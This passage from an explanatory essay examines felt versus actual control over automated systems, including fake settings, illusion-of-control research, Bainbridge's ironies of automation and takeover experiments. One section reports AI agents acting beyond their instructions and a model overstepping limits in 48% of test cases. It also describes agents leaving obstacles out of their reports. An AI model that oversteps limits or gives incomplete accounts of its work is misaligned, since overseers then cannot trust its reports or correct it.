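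Timing is a less helpful explanation. People welcomed the aircraft messages, which came before the action, but so did the opt-out car's announcements and the reasons that the business students read before giving their ratings. The messages about the car's override came afterwards and still improved understanding and trust. Early information clearly gives people more chance to intervene, but these studies don't show that it feels less paternalistic for any other reason.

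The stakes probably matter, although the evidence is thin. Reactance theory predicts that people resist more when an important freedom is at risk, so both good and bad explanations should have larger effects when the stakes are high. In the study of eight apps, however, social media provoked the most reactance, and giving reasons had no significant effect for social media. Margondai and colleagues found nearly the same loss of autonomy for routine and complex decisions (0.11 and 0.09 points), but the decisions were hypothetical, so the students faced no consequences if a complex one went wrong.

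Margondai and colleagues emphasise personality more than any other explanation. Students who were very open to new experiences felt slightly more autonomous with the detailed reasons (3.95 compared with 3.89), while the others felt less autonomous (3.64 compared with 3.80). They conclude that curious people benefit from transparency. But only 182 students were in the more open group, and their gain of 0.06 points could easily be due to chance.

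The contrast between the two types of student is somewhat stronger, with a p-value of about 0.03 by a rough calculation from the published averages. But the researchers examined five personality traits, and with five independent tests a result like this would turn up by chance about one time in seven. They also report that the effect of detailed reasons disappeared by the age of 23 to 25, yet it was as large among the 35 students aged 26 or older as among the youngest. It would be premature to use these findings to design a heating system that gives extraverts fewer reasons.

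Another difficulty is that the studies measured different things. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers and found that human–computer interaction researchers use "autonomy" and "agency" for a wide range of phenomena, from the sense of control to identity. Even within the study of eight apps, the correlation between autonomy and reactance was only moderate (between −0.4 and −0.53), so differences in one accounted for at most 28% of the variation in the other.

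The same message could therefore have different effects depending on the question. The table shows what might happen if a resident with a 19-degree limit reads that cool rooms are good for sleep.

| What she rates | What the statement is about | Possible effect of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, as in the study of eight apps | Whether the system lets the user be in control | None, because the limit stays the same |
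| Reactance, in the same study | Whether the system irritates the user by stating the obvious | An increase, if she already knows about sleep and temperature |
| Autonomy, as in the study of business students | Whether the decision feels like her own | A decrease, if she finds the argument hard to reject |
| Perceived paternalism, on Rochi's scale | Whether the technology means well, even when it overrules her | An increase, because the message tells her that it does |

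Most of the studies also relied on imagined situations or short laboratory sessions. In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021) compared expected with experienced autonomy by asking some people to imagine a choice with a preset answer and giving others the actual choice. Researchers could make the same comparison for a heating system by asking some people to read about its messages and others to receive them for a winter.

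The overall score on Rochi's scale could hide the effect of such messages. If the message about sleep made a resident feel less restricted but also convinced her that the system meant well, the two changes could cancel out.

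## Does feeling in control mean being in control?

Questionnaires about autonomy, reactance or paternalism measure how people feel about a system. The resident who turned the unconnected dial would have rated her heating highly, because the software happened to warm her room at the right time. She would discover that the dial did nothing only when she wanted something the schedule didn't provide.

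### Choosing a lottery ticket

Psychologists first studied this kind of mistake in games of chance, where nobody has any control. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the odds justify. She predicted that people would become overconfident when a game of chance had features of a game of skill, such as competition, familiarity, involvement or choice.

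In her best-known experiment, people bought lottery tickets at work. Some chose their own ticket, while others got one at random. When the experimenter later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another experiment in their review of Langer's work. Ticket holders learned their three numbers either over several days or all at once. On the day of the draw, they could exchange their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

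A high selling price doesn't prove that people expected to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* that some of Langer's tickets showed football players, so people may simply have liked the ticket they picked. They may also have expected to feel worse if they sold a ticket they had chosen and it then won.

Some people may also believe from the start that one ticket is luckier than the others. Suppose 30% of people believe this about the middle ticket of three. If everyone can choose, all of these people take it and report a good chance of winning. If everyone gets a ticket at random, only a third of them (10% of the total) get it. The choosers will then seem more confident on average, even though choosing didn't change anybody's beliefs.

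In 17 experiments with 10,825 people, Klusowski and colleagues found that choice rarely made people more confident unless it improved their chances. Beliefs people already held explained the exceptions. In the first experiment, people either picked three numbers from 1 to 6 or got three at random, and won 20 cents if one of their numbers came up. Those who picked rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and those who got random numbers rated it at 5.45. In another experiment, people could bet up to 50 cents on a single number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average.

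Earlier results were mixed. *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) reports that choice raised people's perceived chance of winning. But *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried and failed four times to replicate Langer's findings and those of a related study. The 17 newer experiments are the strongest evidence, since they were large and the researchers registered their plans in advance. But these experiments tested only choice, so they don't settle whether gradual involvement makes people overconfident.

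The resident's mistake about her dial also differs from a lottery player's. The player can work out that their choice makes no difference, but the resident has good reason to think that a dial on the wall controls the heating.

### Settings that do nothing

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, studied settings whose effects are hard to check. In an interview study and an online study, people used a social media feed with or without controls. One control was a slider for the popularity of the posts, but in one version it only shuffled them. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. They rated their satisfaction about one point higher on a seven-point scale with the fake slider than with no slider.

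When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, users often blamed themselves, even when the control worked at random. This could keep a broken control in use for a long time, because a resident who thinks she set the dial wrong will adjust it again instead of calling the installer.

A larger experiment found a much weaker effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a fake one, a button that swapped the first two threads, or no control. Satisfaction differed by at most about 0.13 points between any two groups on a seven-point scale.

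The slider in the 2018 experiment may have had a real benefit, even when it was fake. The feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider gave people something new to read. In the later experiment, the feed loaded more posts as people scrolled, so they didn't need the slider for that.

Hsu and colleagues estimate that using the fake slider raised the chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. The working slider had no clearly larger effect, so a designer could not have identified the fake one from ratings of felt control. The comparison isn't fully randomized, because people chose whether to use the slider, and only 28% of those with the fake one did.

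The researchers also analysed data from 123 people who used their own Twitter feeds. Those with a slider felt more in control even if they never moved it, but they weren't more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that "I felt in control" can mean either that people could have changed the feed or that they had changed it. A good questionnaire would ask about each separately.

Designers can help users spot a broken control by showing them its effects. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users inspect how their preferences affect it. Ten people compared three versions with increasing numbers of controls. Their experience depended more on whether they could check and repair the results than on how many controls they had.

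### A little real control

A control that works can also have an effect out of proportion to what it lets people change. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to forecast the percentile scores of 20 school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Accurate forecasts could earn a participant up to $5. A statistical model was available, but everyone learned that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants then had to choose between the model and their own judgement for all 20 forecasts.

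Only 32% of participants chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

A second experiment with 816 people varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
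|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

Moving every forecast by the full two percentiles in the right direction would cut the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5. But many more people accepted the model when they could make these small adjustments, and they forecast more accurately as a result, mainly because the model was better than their own judgement.

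These participants knew exactly how far they could adjust the forecasts, but we can't tell from their choices how much control they felt they had. Dietvorst and colleagues infer that people want some control over the outcome but care little how much. If so, letting people make small adjustments could lead them to accept a poor model as readily as a good one, which might make their forecasts worse.

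*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether information could have the same effect. In the study, 280 people forecast hourly bicycle rentals with a model that was off by about 80 bikes on average. People were again more willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts, here by up to 50 bikes. Charts showing how the model used the weather and the time of day made no significant difference. This favours the advocates of intervention over the advocates of information, but only 180 participants had to choose whether to use the model, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of the charts.

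Other replications had mixed results. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly confirmed the benefit of letting people adjust the output. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* confirmed it, but found that giving people influence over the algorithm's design had little effect. These experiments measured whether people would use an algorithm, while the robot survey measured how much agency people expected to have. People may use a tool without feeling that they direct it, which could explain why the result on design seems to conflict with the survey, in which people expected more agency over a robot they had taught themselves.

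### Why the power to take over can fail

A driver with a working steering wheel may still be unable to avoid a crash. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes operators less able to handle the emergencies it leaves to them. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch the machines and take over when something goes wrong.

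Her argument affects all three of the times that determine whether an interruption comes soon enough:

- Time to notice: even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic control may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.
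- Time to decide: operators need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have this time.
- Time to act: skills fade without practice. A practised operator brings the plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct the correction.

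Operators usually have to take over because the plant is behaving abnormally, so they need more skill than usual even though their skills have declined. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automation may require the most training, because its operators rarely get to practise.

She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the system should shut itself down if it fails. That isn't an option for an aircraft in flight, and some failures happen too fast for anyone to respond.

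Bainbridge reported no experiment, and her claims about attention are absolute. Still, the test of Claude Code fits her account of monitoring, since the testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they received more requests. The stop button that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires would not, by itself, have made them read more carefully.

### Late reactions in a driving simulator

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared how much control drivers felt with how they reacted when automation failed. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets and sat at a steering wheel. The car travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour and steered itself past slower traffic on a country road. Once in every automated trip, it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning.

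The researchers tried two ways of dividing the steering. With shared control, the driver and the car could both turn the wheel at the same time. With traded control, the car steered alone until the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, then gave up steering completely until she let go.

After each trip, drivers rated from 1 to 10 whether they had had enough control. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to give higher ratings (slope 0.24, p = 0.014), the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected.

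Complacency may not fully explain the result. Drivers who feel in control might relax and react late, but that alone would not predict that drivers both felt more in control and reacted faster with shared steering. George and colleagues suggest that drivers who react late have to make larger corrections, which may feel more like control, but they didn't test this. The result could also be due to chance. They tested 15 links between ratings and behaviour, and if none were real and the tests were independent, at least one would look this strong about one time in five.

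George and colleagues warn designers that "higher trust can delay takeovers". Drivers in their experiment rated their trust in the car, but they report no link between those ratings and reaction time. They cite earlier research on complacency, so the warning may well be right, but it isn't a finding of this experiment.

The comparison between the two steering modes gives Bainbridge some support. Drivers who kept steering alongside the car reacted sooner and had more time to spare before a collision. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the researchers detecting the driver's response differently in the two modes.

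The experiment doesn't test the rest of her argument. Each person drove for about 14 minutes in total, knew that the automation might fail, and experienced a failure on every automated trip. So it can't show whether drivers lose skills over months of using automation, or stop paying attention when nothing goes wrong for half an hour.

Drivers also rated whether the car had understood their intentions. They gave higher ratings when the steering wheel pushed against them less, even though the car was following a recorded path and understood nothing about them. George and colleagues therefore caution that feeling in control does not prove that a driver has the ability or authority to change what happens. Mode confusion can also mislead drivers, as it did the driver who believed that the opt-out automation was already on. Clear, accurate reports from the car could correct such mistakes.

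### What a system reports about itself

A resident who doubts her heating app can check a thermometer, but someone who gives an AI agent an afternoon of office work may have only the agent's account of what it did. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI agents had sometimes acted beyond their instructions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models overstep their limits when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, running without safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A good score on this test reassures users about the model's actions, but they need separate evidence about its reports, because a model can keep to its limits and still leave something out of its report.

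Omissions are hard to catch because every sentence in the report may be true. Suppose an agent completes 200 tasks and runs into an obstacle, such as a missing file, in 20 of them, but reports only 15 of the obstacles. Of the 185 task reports that mention no problem, five are incomplete. A user who checks ten of the 185 at random has about a one in four chance of finding any of the five. She could have stopped or corrected the agent each time, but she didn't know of any reason to.

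The five kinds of message that might keep a resident informed are only as useful as they are accurate. A convincing message may even do harm if it stops her from checking.

Users therefore need evidence that doesn't come from the system they are checking. Bainbridge mentions a proposal to wire a plant's most important displays directly to the process and use the computer only for detail. For an office agent, the equivalent could be a record kept by the file system or a statement from the bank. In the heating example, an ordinary thermometer beside the bed would be enough.

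### Is it wrong to design for the feeling?

Defenders of controls that do nothing say that feeling in control has value in itself. In CNN's *Illusion of control*, Langer said that such buttons "do have a psychological effect". A pedestrian who presses a button at a crossing may find the wait easier, even if the lights follow a fixed timetable. Wallston's view that feeling in control matters more for health than being in control would support this defence.

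Newer experiments on choice weaken the case for fake controls. Klusowski and colleagues let some people choose one of four identical chocolates and gave others one at random. Those who chose rated their satisfaction at 7.11 on a nine-point scale, and the others at 7.00, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Together with the small effect of the fake slider, this suggests that designers may be deceiving people for very little benefit.

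Medicine has had a similar debate about placebos. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 76% of people accepted placebo treatment if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% never accepted it. The American Medical Association prohibits placebos without the patient's consent. Some placebos work even if patients know what they are taking, so doctors don't always have to choose between honesty and the benefit. This is harder for designers, because few people would feel in control of a dial they knew wasn't connected.

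Hsu and colleagues consider fake settings on social media rarely ethical, partly because many people get their news there and need to know how the platform selects it. They do imagine exceptions, such as a platform secretly ignoring a request for more dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder, on the grounds that she would want this protection. But this is technology paternalism, and it is especially hard to resist because the user can't overrule a decision when the setting falsely shows that her request was granted.

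The argument about responsibility is stronger. George and colleagues cite research showing that people are less willing to accept moral responsibility for something they don't feel they caused. A driver who feels like a passenger may stop watching the road, so designers have a reason to strengthen her sense of control, for instance by requiring her to keep her hands on the wheel.

However, if she can't prevent a crash, the same feeling makes her accept blame that belongs to someone else. In the simulator, drivers felt responsible with both kinds of steering after the researchers told them to intervene, even though the car failed without warning. Liu and Xu tie responsibility to whether a person's decision affects the outcome. If a doctor corrects an AI diagnosis and the software overrides the correction, the doctor has not had meaningful control.

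Designers can encourage the feeling of control without deceiving anyone if they connect it to a control that works, as in Shneiderman's thermostat. A fake control can also be dangerous when something goes wrong, because someone who has pressed a stop button that doesn't work may wait for the machine to stop instead of unplugging it.

### Measuring both kinds of control in one test

George and colleagues recommend starting with a situation where the automation and the user are likely to conflict, then comparing what users feel with what they do. For the heating system, researchers could deliberately turn down the heat while residents were at home. The residents would agree in advance to occasional mistakes, and the rooms would stay at a safe temperature.

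The difference metric can put both kinds of control on the same scale. To measure actual control, the researchers would record how often the bedroom was warm again within 90 minutes in homes with an override, then subtract the figure for homes without one. Some rooms would warm up anyway, for example because the resident happened to walk past a sensor. If the figures were 75% and 15%, actual control would be 60 percentage points.

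The researchers would measure felt control by asking residents to estimate the same two chances for their own home. A resident who answered 90% and 10% would have a felt control of 80 points, 20 more than her actual control. The table uses invented figures to show how the results might guide a designer.

| Version of the heating | Felt control | Actual control | What the designer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
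| Working dial, message before each change | 70 | 65 | Leave it alone |
| Working dial, no message | 70 | 20 | Warn residents earlier, because they notice the cold too late |
| Message, but a dial that gives no sign of working | 25 | 60 | Add a light or a sound |
| Unconnected dial | 70 | 0 | Connect it |

Three of these versions would score equally on a questionnaire alone. Users of the dial that gives no sign of working can control their heating but don't believe they can, and a test of behaviour alone would not reveal this.

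The first mistake should come after several weeks without problems. If it came on the first day, residents would still be watching the new system closely, and the test would miss the decline in attention that worried Bainbridge. The researchers should ask residents how in control they feel shortly before the mistake. But Hsu and colleagues avoided asking people what they expected, because the question can change their expectations. Some homes should therefore receive the questions only after the mistake, to show whether being asked made residents more watchful.

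After the first mistake, residents will know that the heating can fail, so researchers can test each household's response to an unexpected failure only once. They could need nearly 200 homes with an override, and as many without one, to measure actual control to within ten percentage points.
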